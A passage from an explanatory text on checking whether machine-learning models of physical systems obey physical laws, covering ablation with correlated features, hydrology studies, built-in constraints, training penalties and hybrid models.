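A requirement can also be too loose to catch an error. In the earlier humidity example, a network trained without sunlight data learned a slope of −2 instead of the true −1. It would pass a test requiring only that its predicted evaporation fall as humidity rises. To catch the error, a test would have to specify the size of the effect, which a researcher would need to get from an experiment or an established theory.

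All of these tests check a network against known physics, so passing them cannot establish a new mechanism. A clear failure, however, can disprove the claim that the network follows the law being tested.

### Retraining without a feature

Another option is an ablation experiment, which means retraining the network without a feature. Each version of the network needs several training runs, because accuracy also varies by chance between runs.

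The effect of removing a feature depends heavily on which features remain. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Without x₁, the best prediction is 1.9x₂, which leaves only 5% of the target's variance unexplained. Removing x₂ instead also leaves 5% unexplained, but removing both leaves all of it unexplained. A researcher who removed one feature at a time might conclude that neither matters much, although the target depends equally on both. Removing correlated features as a group avoids this mistake.

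Hydrologists often give a river model fixed descriptions of each catchment, such as its elevation and soil, in the hope that it will learn how landscape affects flow. Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) tested this assumption in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* by retraining networks without the descriptions. These networks performed nearly as well, particularly in tests outside the training sample, so most of the skill came from the weather data.

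Retraining a network without a feature does not show whether the original network responds to that feature correctly. An LSTM might need temperature for accurate forecasts and still predict that the river will rise on a warm, dry day. Similarly, error nearly doubled when Karamov and Karamov removed dent depth, which supports the claim that their network needed depth, but not that its correction follows the right physical law.

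### Building the physics into the network

Researchers can build a physical law into a network instead of testing for it afterwards. Some networks, for example, move water through explicit stores, so they cannot create or lose any. Passing a water-balance test shows that this constraint works, but not that the network learned conservation from the data. Li and colleagues regard building in laws and testing for them as complementary, because a network that conserves water by design may still fail tests of energy or momentum.

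A penalty during training gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed constraint. In the Burgers network, the average squared violation of the equation was about 0.0002 over the time range used for training, but 0.33 between times 1 and 2, more than a thousand times larger.

Constraints can also reduce accuracy. When Kumar forced predicted risk to rise with shaking and fall with distance and groundwater depth, the boosted trees' accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 69.3%. The solver proved that the constrained model met the requirement on shaking, but the model still broke the other three. A different tree-based model with constraints on all four features met three of the four requirements and was 67.2% accurate. The unconstrained model might have been more accurate because it used patterns specific to Christchurch, such as a link between shaking and soil type, which is not in the data. In that case,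 it could do well on other sites in the city but badly in another earthquake.

Hybrid models combine a network with physical equations, and some evidence suggests that they cope better with new conditions. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, found that hybrid river models coped better than both conventional and purely data-driven models. This advantage may depend on how much freedom the network has. In many hybrids, the network sets the parameters of the physical equations and can change them over time. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, report evidence that this flexibility can undermine physical consistency while improving predictions only slightly. A network that can adjust these parameters every day can use them to fit errors in the data, so hybrid models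 also need direct tests.
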